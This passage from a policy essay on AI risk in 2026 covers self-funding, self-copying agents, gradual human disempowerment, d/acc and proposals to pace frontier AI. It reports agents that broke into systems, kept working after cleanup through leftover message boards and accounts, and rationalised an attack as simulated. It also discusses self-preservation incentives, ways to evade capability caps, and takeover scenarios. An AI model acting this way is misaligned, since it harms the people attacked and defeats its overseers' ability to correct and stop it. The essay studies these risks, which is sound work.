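None of the 2026 agents reached this stage. OpenAI stopped the tests and isolated the model, and AISI worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what its agent had left behind. The agents could not prevent this because they ran on computers that people controlled.

A small part of the Hugging Face incident is relevant to the premise. In early July, OpenAI's security staff rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused, which erased the message board. The agents had a new one by 8 July, the day OpenAI completed the rebuild. Similarly, one of AISI's agents left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. No agent copied itself in either case, but information survived, and it was enough for new agents to continue earlier work after people thought they had dealt with it.

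The Automaton is a better test of the premise because Conway Research designed it to hold its own money and copy itself. COAI Research argues that an agent which stops existing when it cannot pay has a built-in reason to protect itself, gather resources and resist being shut down. It is under the most pressure to break its rules when its money is about to run out. If it does well, it buys more computing power, which can earn it more money, and it soon has more copies than one creator can supervise.

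This is plausible, but COAI Research relies on studies of other AI systems and did not test the Automaton. The 2026 incidents do not settle the question either, because those agents were trying to finish tasks and had no balance to protect. They show that an agent can break its rules under pressure even when its survival is not threatened. To find out whether such a threat makes agents break rules more often, researchers could give otherwise identical Automatons different balances and count how often each one breaks its constitution.

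COAI Research also argues that a written constitution is a weak safeguard. Words such as "harm" and "genuine value" require judgement, and an agent capable of applying them can also interpret them in its own favour. The agent cannot edit the file containing the three laws, but it can edit much of the code around it. An outside evaluation may also become obsolete the next time the agent changes itself.

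Mythos 5's convenient conclusion that its victim was simulated is very close to the self-serving interpretation COAI Research has in mind. Written rules still help, since the plain instruction not to attack stopped most of the replayed attacks. But they are unreliable on their own, so COAI Research also wants outside monitoring and human approval for irreversible actions.

People who are less worried about the Automaton have three main replies.

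Model providers can cut an Automaton off, which is the dependence that Buterin criticised. When an Automaton reproduces, it copies its program and instructions but not the model it runs on, so a model provider could in principle stop a parent and all its descendants together. This is probably the best reason not to fear the version of February 2026. It would be a much weaker reason if the agents could run a good enough open model on rented machines, because no single company could then withdraw the model.

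Another reply is that the agents seem to earn very little. Wen describes agents that spent much more than they earned and ran out of credits within minutes, and the number of registrations does not show how many agents ever covered their costs. Both figures come from the project's first days, so neither shows how many agents were still running at the end of the year.

Low earnings are reassuring only while costs stay high. If 1,000 agents each leave an average of 0.8 copies that survive long enough to reproduce, the population will die out after about 5,000 agents in total. If falling costs raise the average to 1.2, the twentieth generation alone will have about 38,000. A modest change in profitability can therefore determine whether the population dies out or grows. TBPN Digest reports that Wen is counting on models becoming cheaper to run. The calculation ignores competition among copies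 for the same customers, which would slow growth.

The last reply is that customers will desert an agent that harms people. COAI Research objects that this works only while the customers are people. A more immediate problem is that an agent may not need customers at all. According to TBPN Digest, some early agents tried to make money on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and traders profit from other people's losing bets.

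Official tests of self-replication measure a harder skill than the Automaton's, because they include obtaining a copy of the model itself. *RepliBench*, which AISI researchers published in April 2025, divides replication into gaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), installing it on new machines and keeping it running there. The five models tested could do many of these tasks, such as renting cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to make copies that would last. The researchers concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion should not be applied to models from late 2026.

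Even an agent that could copy itself perfectly would need somewhere to run, money to pay for it, and a way to keep companies and governments from removing it. The claim that people would never manage to remove it is the least supported part of the argument, and evidence for it would arrive too late to be useful.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also be permanently disempowered without any agent disobeying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen, and COAI Research summarises the paper. It starts from the observation that large institutions serve people partly because they need people. Governments depend on taxes from people's work, companies depend on employees, and markets respond to what consumers buy. When people withhold their work, money or support, the institutions have to take notice.

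If AI does the work, this pressure weakens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies can more easily ignore its citizens, and a company run by agents has no staff who might object or resign. These effects reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, which also influence the economy. Replacing people with AI may make sense for each organisation, and those that refuse may fall behind their competitors. People may also stop developing skills they expect AI to replace, which would make the change harder to reverse.

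In terms of feedback distance, this is a loss of voice, meaning that everyone except the agents' owners loses the means to influence what the owners do. It could happen even if every agent followed its owner's instructions exactly and the owner read every log. The first three premises of Buterin's argument would then hardly matter. COAI Research regards the Automaton as a working example of the process, because it can replace a worker, a manager and an investor at once. The Automaton is designed to do this, but it cannot cover its server costs, so it has not displaced anyone.

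The slow route is open to several objections. Besides being useful to institutions, people influence them by voting, owning property, bringing lawsuits and protesting, none of which requires a job. Retired people, for example, have a lot of political influence in many democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, even though it earns large sums from oil, which requires few workers. Other oil states have used the income to avoid answering to their citizens. The comparison suggests that much depends on how strong a country's institutions are when the new source of wealth arrives.

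Who owns the agents' money also matters. When one agent pays another, the money may still belong to a person, who can spend it differently. COAI Research's scenario of a market without people applies fully only if agents come to hold substantial wealth that no person can direct. The Automaton's wallet is a step in that direction, though a creator who controls the machine may still be able to access the wallet.

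The most serious doubt is whether the loss of control would be permanent. A gradual change gives people time to notice and respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that handing work to AI is not enough to cause permanent disempowerment, since people may keep the right to make the important decisions and the ability to replace the systems. The loss would be permanent only if those options disappeared too. Under Kulveit and colleagues' mechanism they might, because the people best placed to reverse the change would be those who had gained most from it. But societies have sometimes taken power back from entrenched groups, and nobody has shown that AI would make this impossible.

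No single event marks the loss, so incident reports would not reveal it. COAI Research proposes regularly measuring human influence over the economy, politics and culture. Useful measures might include the share of public revenue that comes from wages, or how often officials overturn an AI's recommendation. A fall in either would not prove disempowerment, since the wage share could fall while citizens kept full control of public spending, but it would show where to check whether people could still change course.

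## Steering which kinds of AI are built

If people could one day lose the ability to change course, it matters which course they choose while they still can. Buterin's February post recommended choosing AI's direction over speeding it up, but it was too short to argue the case. Filled in, the argument has four premises:

- Inevitability: AI will advance quickly whatever any one person or company does.
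- Replaceability: if somebody stops adding to that speed, somebody else will do the work instead.
- Steerability: people can still influence which kinds of AI exist, and which come first.
- Lock-in: some directions end in states that nobody can leave.

If all four premises are true, people who care about the outcome should work on the direction of AI, because working on its speed changes little and a wrong direction may be permanent. But the first premise may also weaken the case for working on direction, because if nobody can affect how fast AI advances, it isn't obvious why anybody could affect where it goes.

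### From Bostrom to d/acc

The idea is older than the current dispute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, that means getting vaccines and sensors before new biological weapons spread.

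Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea more fully in the academic paper *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive technologies, which protect people from its effects, and from substitutes, which provide the same benefit at lower risk, such as solar power in place of coal. The approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

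*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responds to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that celebrated technology and markets almost without reservation. Buterin agreed that delay does great harm but argued that the pursuit of profit alone would not steer technology in the best directions. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His main addition to Bostrom's idea was a concern with power. He disliked plans to save the world by giving a small group extreme power and hoping they use it wisely.

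Buterin supported this with nine polls on social media, which asked whether people would rather let a single body monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay in every poll. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, is otherwise sympathetic to the essay, but he pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that people who follow a founder of Ethereum tend to be interested in alternatives to central authority.

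In January 2025 Buterin added measures to d/acc to slow harmful uses of AI. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) reports that he proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, and a way to temporarily cut the world's computing power. This brought d/acc closer to Bostrom's version, which had included delay from the start.

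### Judging whether a technology is defensive

Buterin judges a technology by whether it makes it easier to attack people or easier for people to protect themselves. He defines an attack as acting against people's interests in ways they have to respond to. He prefers protection that doesn't depend on a large central body.

Air filters are a clear example of a technology that protects people without giving attackers a new way to cause harm. In a school, they slow the spread of airborne diseases, whether natural or engineered, even before anyone knows that an outbreak has begun.

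An AI that finds flaws in software is harder to classify. A developer can use it to repair a program, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used the same skill to attack. Whether the tool favours defence or attack depends largely on who acts faster. If both sides discover a flaw on the same day, an attacker can exploit it that day. A cloud company that repairs its systems within hours may be safe, while a hospital that installs updates once a month stays exposed for weeks. Giving the tool to defenders first would help, which is Bostrom's point about the order of arrival.

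Nielsen expects it to be very hard to classify technologies as offensive or defensive, because most have both uses. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. A group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that doesn't make the vaccine an offensive technology. Buterin accepts that some cases are unclear but compares "defence" to "freedom", a concept that remains useful even though people argue about where it applies. His reply is helpful for deciding whether to fund air filters, but less so for a general AI model, which can be useful for both attack and defence.

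### Whether fast progress is inevitable

Buterin wrote that the exponential will happen "regardless of what any of us do". He was probably right if he meant any one of us, because several companies in more than one country build advanced models, and the others would continue if one stopped. The claim is false if he meant all of us together, since AI advances only because people buy chips, train models and hire researchers.

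People have also given up dangerous technologies before, including very profitable ones. Nielsen lists asbestos and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. These examples are encouraging but imperfect, because substitutes were available and no country had to fear that a rival would gain a military advantage by continuing to use them.

The belief that AI progress is inevitable can be self-fulfilling, depending on why companies race. Suppose there are ten companies, and each would slow down if it expected at least seven others to do the same. They will all race if they all expect a race, and all slow down if they all expect restraint. In this case, an influential person who tells everyone that progress is unstoppable makes it harder to stop. But if each company gains by racing whatever the others do, changing their expectations won't help, and slowing down would require an enforceable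 agreement.

Nielsen thinks the question "but what if China did it first?" is partly self-fulfilling. In his view, people who use it to justify their work have already given up a lot of agency to a larger system.

Buterin was less fatalistic than his post suggests. In a debate the following month, he argued that reaching artificial general intelligence in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four, according to Coinlive. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a four-hundred-year delay unacceptable, but he questioned whether humanity could choose the slower path. Francis (2026) reports in *Crypto Bubble Check* that by November Buterin supported slowing the race to build data centres.

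### Who is replaceable

If an engineer leaves an AI company and the company hires someone 95% as productive, the company loses only 5% of one engineer's work. Finding such a replacement is plausible when thousands of qualified people want the job. It is less plausible when the engineer has rare skills, and the reasoning doesn't apply to large groups, because a company can't replace half its researchers in a month. A resignation can also persuade other people.

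In late 2026, the writer Scott Alexander opposed making "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA) the main strategy for people at AI companies, although he supported advocacy for a global pause. Among his critics, Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue. He thinks quitting a major lab while raising the alarm obviously works.

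Alexander wanted to keep open a "plan C", in which the more responsible companies build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as they can, then use their lead to make it safer. Buterin (2026) objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is much the same as an openly domineering plan, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to reach dangerous AI before the bad guys do.

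Plan C assumes that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, which is close to what Buterin himself wrote in February. That assumption alone does not favour steering, since it can equally support trying to win the race. Buterin rejects plan C more because of who would hold the power. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he wants wider defensive capacity, broader access to open-weight models, and split weights for other models, presumably so that no single party can run them alone.

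People who work on steering which kinds of AI are built are also replaceable, unless nobody else would do their work. That may often be the case because, as Nielsen argues, markets supply too little safety and security. Both are partly public goods, which benefit people who don't pay for them. He notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. So somebody who builds a free tool for checking what an agent has done is probably harder to replace than somebody who makes a popular chatbot slightly faster.

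This partly reconciles the claim that AI is inevitable with the claim that it can be steered. Competition can make the overall speed of AI development hard to change, while a little money or talent can still make a large difference to neglected projects. But if so, steering is weakest when the dangerous direction is the most profitable one.

Buterin cites environmental policy as evidence that people can steer technology. He argues that solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund research, and that the ozone layer is recovering because of an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol. Solar power is a good example of steering. The Montreal Protocol worked by phasing out harmful chemicals, so it is also evidence that governments can stop a technology.

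### Directions that nobody can leave

Buterin's 2023 essay describes two possible traps, one of which is a permanent dictatorship. Past dictators were limited because soldiers and officials sometimes refused to fire on crowds or carry out atrocities, and because regimes could not watch everybody. A robot army that always obeyed would remove the first limit, and AI that interpreted surveillance data could remove the second, leaving opponents nowhere to regroup. Better control of AI by its owner would not prevent this, because the AI already does exactly what its owner wants.

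In the other trap, people become something like pets of a much more intelligent AI. Buterin asks readers to imagine they are legally the slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that they could talk the child into signing a paper setting them free. He also expects that societies that let AI make decisions would outcompete those that insist on human control.

Nielsen finds this plausible but points out that people still run chess, even though computers play it far better. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because tournament organisers lose nothing by excluding computers when audiences want to watch people play. A company that excluded a superhuman AI from its business might lose its customers to one that didn't. It is hard to prove that either trap would be permanent, but even without certainty, people can prefer a direction that is easier to leave.

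### Agents that leave decisions to people

For Buterin, steering mostly means building tools that people use to think and act, such as the drawing software and brain-computer interfaces in his 2023 essay. The essay also mentions the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to split an AI "mind" into separate parts for interpreting information, making plans and carrying them out, with people giving feedback in between. In the file-clearing example, one part would propose files to delete, an employee would approve a list, and a separate part would delete the files on that list but could not add to it.

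He also wants crypto wallets to do more to explain what their owners are signing and to protect them from scams. This would be useful when an agent asks its owner to approve a payment. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a broader category of "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

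### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose a more radical change of direction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world but have no goals in it. One component would generate theories that could account for the available data, and another would answer questions with probabilities that take the different theories into account.

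Considering several theories matters when the likeliest one is wrong. Suppose a Scientist AI has to estimate the chance that deleting a folder would destroy the only copy of something important. On the evidence, there is a 90% chance that backups are running, in which case the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that somebody has switched them off, in which case it is 40%. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.041

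or about 4%. A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would report 0.1%.

Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help human researchers and to act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the software would block the deletion in this example. The guardrail could work at the agent's speed, which a human reviewer usually can't.

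A Scientist AI's estimates still have to be accurate in unusual situations, where there is little data, and somebody has to define harm and choose the threshold. It may also be easy to turn one into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask which action is most likely to earn money and have a program carry out each answer. A system without goals of its own is therefore safe only if people don't give it goals and tools.

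### Limits on self-funding agents

The Automaton's designers could require a person's signature for payments above, say, $50, or let it create a copy only if a named person agrees to be responsible for the copy. These limits are milder than the ban on fully autonomous agents that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. They restrict the agent's use of money and its replication because these could let it keep running after its creator stops monitoring it.

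However, anyone who can write the software can leave out the limits, so enforcement would probably depend on the companies that rent servers and provide models. The legal liability that Buterin proposed in 2025 would also require finding the person responsible. An Automaton stores its creator's crypto address, but that address doesn't necessarily identify the person.

### The demand for agents

A serious objection to all this is that agents are more useful than tools, so companies will build them anyway. Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read the advice, while an agent can act at once. Agents may also get better at thinking because they can choose which facts to look up, which experiments to run and which calculations deserve more time.

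People's behaviour so far is consistent with this. For example, experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than new users do. Buterin himself predicted that societies which insist on human control would lose to those which don't, which is a version of the same objection.

How useful an agent is to its owner depends partly on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose that leaving an agent unsupervised saves a company $100 per job, but one job in 1,000 does $500,000 of damage to an outsider. The company gains $100 per job if it doesn't have to pay for the damage, but if it does, it loses an average of $400 per job and would do better to supervise the agent.

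Liability could therefore change which agents are profitable without anyone having to decide which are good. It also partly addresses Nielsen's complaint that d/acc lacks a way to change the market so that safety is profitable. He mentions an AI safety tax as another possibility. But liability works only if a court can trace the damage, the owner can afford to pay, and someone survives to sue.

### Safety work that speeds AI up

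The argument for steering assumes that people can influence which kinds of AI are built without speeding up AI development much. Nielsen questions this in another 2023 essay, *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. Practical alignment work, which gets models to behave as their developers and users want, also makes them more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He compares ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he argues, the public would have paid far less attention to AI.

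A guardrail for agents could have the same effect. If it cuts serious errors per job by 80%, and companies respond by giving agents four times as many jobs, total serious errors fall by 20%. With six times as many jobs, they rise by 20%. The extra investment that reliable agents attract could also bring more dangerous models sooner, which this calculation leaves out.

Nielsen's objection applies more strongly to some kinds of safety work than to others. Air filters protect people without making AI more profitable, while a method that makes agents reliable enough to handle payments protects people and also makes AI more profitable. People who want to steer which kinds of AI are built therefore have a reason to prefer work that companies would not have paid for themselves, where they are also hardest to replace.

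### Verdon's case for acceleration

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded Extropic and posts online as Beff Jezos, is a leading advocate of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. He debated Buterin in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast released on 25 March and again on 9 April by a16z crypto, which is part of Andreessen's investment firm.

BitcoinEthereumNews' *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?* paraphrases Verdon's argument that broad competition spreads power faster than regulation or technical design can concentrate it, and that developers who slow down to build safeguards may let less scrupulous ones get ahead. The article adds that Buterin's blockchain tools operate in software, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips that few organisations can afford. Blockchain votes can also take weeks, and rich participants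 can buy more votes.

The point about chips is a good criticism of blockchain governance, but it also weakens the case for relying on competition. If only a few organisations can afford to compete, their rivalry may not give most people any more power.

Competition may also fail to keep the competitors equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Buterin explained that this depends on how AI grows. If two AIs both grow exponentially at the same rate and one starts out twice as capable, it stays twice as capable. But if growth itself speeds up as an AI becomes more capable, the lead widens. One simple model is

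growth per year = 0.1 × capability²

If the two AIs start at 2 and 1 on some scale, after four years they will be at 10 and about 1.7, so the leader will be about six times as capable. In Buterin's worst case, one developer makes a sudden leap and uses it to find all the other improvements first. Nobody knows which pattern AI will follow, so relying on competition alone would be risky.

Verdon's position may be less absolute than the slogan. In an earlier debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, he eventually accepted that some technologies should possibly be banned, according to *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*. If so, he and Buterin disagree mainly about which technologies are dangerous enough and who should decide.

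### Acting before the effects are known

Even people who agree on the goal may not know which kinds of AI to steer towards. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change while its effects are still unknown, but that by the time people understand them, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust from untarred roads.

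Self-funding agents were still easy to regulate in February 2026. Requiring a person to approve each copy of an agent would have caused little disruption, but the evidence that copying was dangerous was mostly theoretical. If millions of businesses come to depend on such agents, there will be much better evidence about their effects, but also much stronger opposition to restricting them.

Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can correct later, so that mistakes do little damage and are found quickly. This doesn't require an accurate forecast. A designer who doesn't know whether self-copying agents will be harmful can still build in a way to recall the copies. For the same reason, a company might pay to keep an archive until it knows whether it needs it.

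Bostrom's 2002 paper warned that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Nielsen describes how societies usually deal with dangerous technology: people see the harm, respond, and develop better ways to govern it. He regards d/acc as a way to strengthen this process, but thinks it isn't nearly sufficient if there are "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make and could destroy civilisation. He suspects that the only sensible protection against them is never to discover them.

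Small risks of irreversible failure also accumulate. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 2% risk of such a failure, the chance of getting through 30 generations would be about 55%. Halving the risk with better defences would raise that chance to about 74%. That still leaves about a one in four chance of disaster, unless the risk keeps falling. Steering away from a kind of AI that is too dangerous to try even once requires everyone able to build it to hold back, and the premise of inevitability gives little reason to expect that they will.

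## Slowing AI development

By late 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for ways to make everyone hold back at once. Their case resembles Buterin's complaint about the Automaton, applied to a whole society. A person corrects an agent by noticing a mistake and stepping in. A society corrects an industry by noticing a harm, arguing about it and changing its laws or habits. That takes much longer, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Roughly,

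change between corrections = speed of AI progress × time society needs to respond

If a legislature takes 18 months to respond to a harm and companies release a much stronger model every three months, the new law will be six generations out of date when it takes effect. If they release one every nine months, the law will be two generations out of date.

Institutions are slow to respond to AI. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's health portal, the government learned of it 12 weeks later, longer than the gap between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the Act's rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full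 day to greet another tree. Ojha replies in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that this slowness is often a virtue, because institutions use the time to deliberate and consult, but agrees that it creates a timing problem when each round of AI improvement takes only weeks.

Slowing AI gives people more time to respond to harm, but speeding up their response is sometimes easier. For example, OpenAI could have told the Australian government weeks earlier without affecting AI progress. It is much harder to make elections, trials or medical studies ten times faster. And if a harm is irreversible by the time people notice it, a slower pace helps only if they use the extra time to prevent it.

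### Pause, cap or delay

People who want to slow AI down have different measures in mind:

- Pause: companies stop training stronger models until a certain date, or until they meet some condition.
- Cap: companies keep working, but none may build a model above a set level of capability, or of something easier to measure that tends to go with capability.
- Required delay: companies may take the next step, but only after waiting a set time since the last one.

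A required delay between AI models would do little if each model already took two years to develop, but it would matter much more if AI sped up AI research. Suppose a model helps build its successor in 60 days, the successor helps build the next in 30, and the time keeps halving. In theory, any number of models could be built within 120 days. The need for chips and experiments would slow development well before that, but people would still have very little time to react. A compulsory 75-day wait after each model would limit development to about five models a year, however capable they became, though companies could respond by making each model a bigger advance over the last.

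### The July letter and Amodei's essays

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

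The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, where he endorses their request. Fortune (2026) calls the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political situation. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A government could evidently stop one company from offering a model, but the letter was about the pace of the whole field.

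By September some of the signatories wanted to go further. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is about more capable agents than those in the real attack, which did little economic harm.

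His plan had three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that somebody can verify what the companies promise.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

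Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

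A wait of 60 to 90 days would let a company upgrade the model that does its research about four to six times a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that this period could grow. That rule is much weaker, since it would allow up to 26 upgrades a year. The older model can presumably keep working during the wait, so the rule limits how fast the model doing the research improves but does not stop the research.

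Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. A short commentary by Downes (2026), also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if companies decide for themselves when their safeguards are adequate, but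 a rising limit may still hold a company back for years if an outside body sets the conditions beforehand and judges whether the company has met them.

The suggested yardstick comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so that a perplexity of 4 means it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The formula is

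perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the exponent alone, which they call the loss. Pachocki thinks that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that most other techniques merely harness it. If so, perplexity tracks the source of progress, whereas tests of particular skills soon become too easy.

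Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures four days after Altman and Brockman's statement. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In that second stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Perplexity measures the model before this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

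In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a year of progress would take about 23 months under a cap. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve. The past rate may also be a poor guide, because a company that could no longer improve the first stage of training would move its money and staff to the second.

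*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes another way to evade the cap. A company could train an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would look very weak. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones may be hard to tell from ordinary changes in how a company trains its models.

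Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a cap ends. Researchers would keep discovering better methods while it lasted, and companies could then apply them all at once. Suppose a cap holds for a year and companies need only three months afterwards to return to the old trend. They would make 15 months of progress in three, five times the original speed. The feedback argument implies that this rush would be the worst time for society to have to correct anything. Larsen and colleagues reply that the benefit of the extra time may still outweigh the harm from the rush, and that regulators could avoid the rush by lifting the cap gradually. They favour the cap despite its faults, provided a reasonable third party enforces it, and would like it better if it also limited the search for new training methods.

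### Moving computing power away from research

Another way to slow progress is to limit what companies use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move much of that power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. In the paper's example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research unrelated to capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

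This would probably be easier for companies to accept than a pause, because they could keep selling their existing products and might even sell more of them. It would also take effect while companies were still finding new methods, since most new ideas need experiments, which require chips. Kaplan attributes most recent gains to better methods rather than larger training runs, but he too calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

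Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway process of AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely too little time to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

Some of the information needed for such a scheme is beginning to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Outsiders cannot verify this information without an auditor.

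### Those who want to stop

Others think all of this is too weak. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. In 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The AI Safety Newsletter put the number of signatories at over 50,000. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but, as of October 2025, no leader of an AI company.

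Unlike the pause, which would have ended on a set date regardless of what anyone had learned, the ban would end only when its conditions were met. Those conditions are much harder to meet than a requirement that a company consider its own safeguards adequate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has also drafted an international agreement called Plan S. Larsen and Dean suggest it as one of two durable arrangements to pursue in the year their own plan might gain.

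Amodei and these critics disagree mainly about whether anyone can make very powerful AI safe in the time available. Amodei believes the risks can be very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, an extra year or two may be enough, but if he is wrong, a 90-day wait between models only postpones the disaster, and the critics' demand for proof first makes more sense.

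A ban has to be enforced until the conditions for lifting it are met, which could take decades. Secret projects become easier as chips and methods improve, so a ban that governments can enforce in 2027 might be much harder to enforce in 2040. That is a reason to prepare for stricter enforcement, and it also means that safety research will need some of the time a ban gains.

### Rivals who keep going

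Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma in which no company can risk slowing down alone. Around June, Scientific American published the remark that "Elon Musk would never slow down." By September, Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but this is weak evidence of what he would do if a rival secretly kept going, because approving the proposal required nothing of him.

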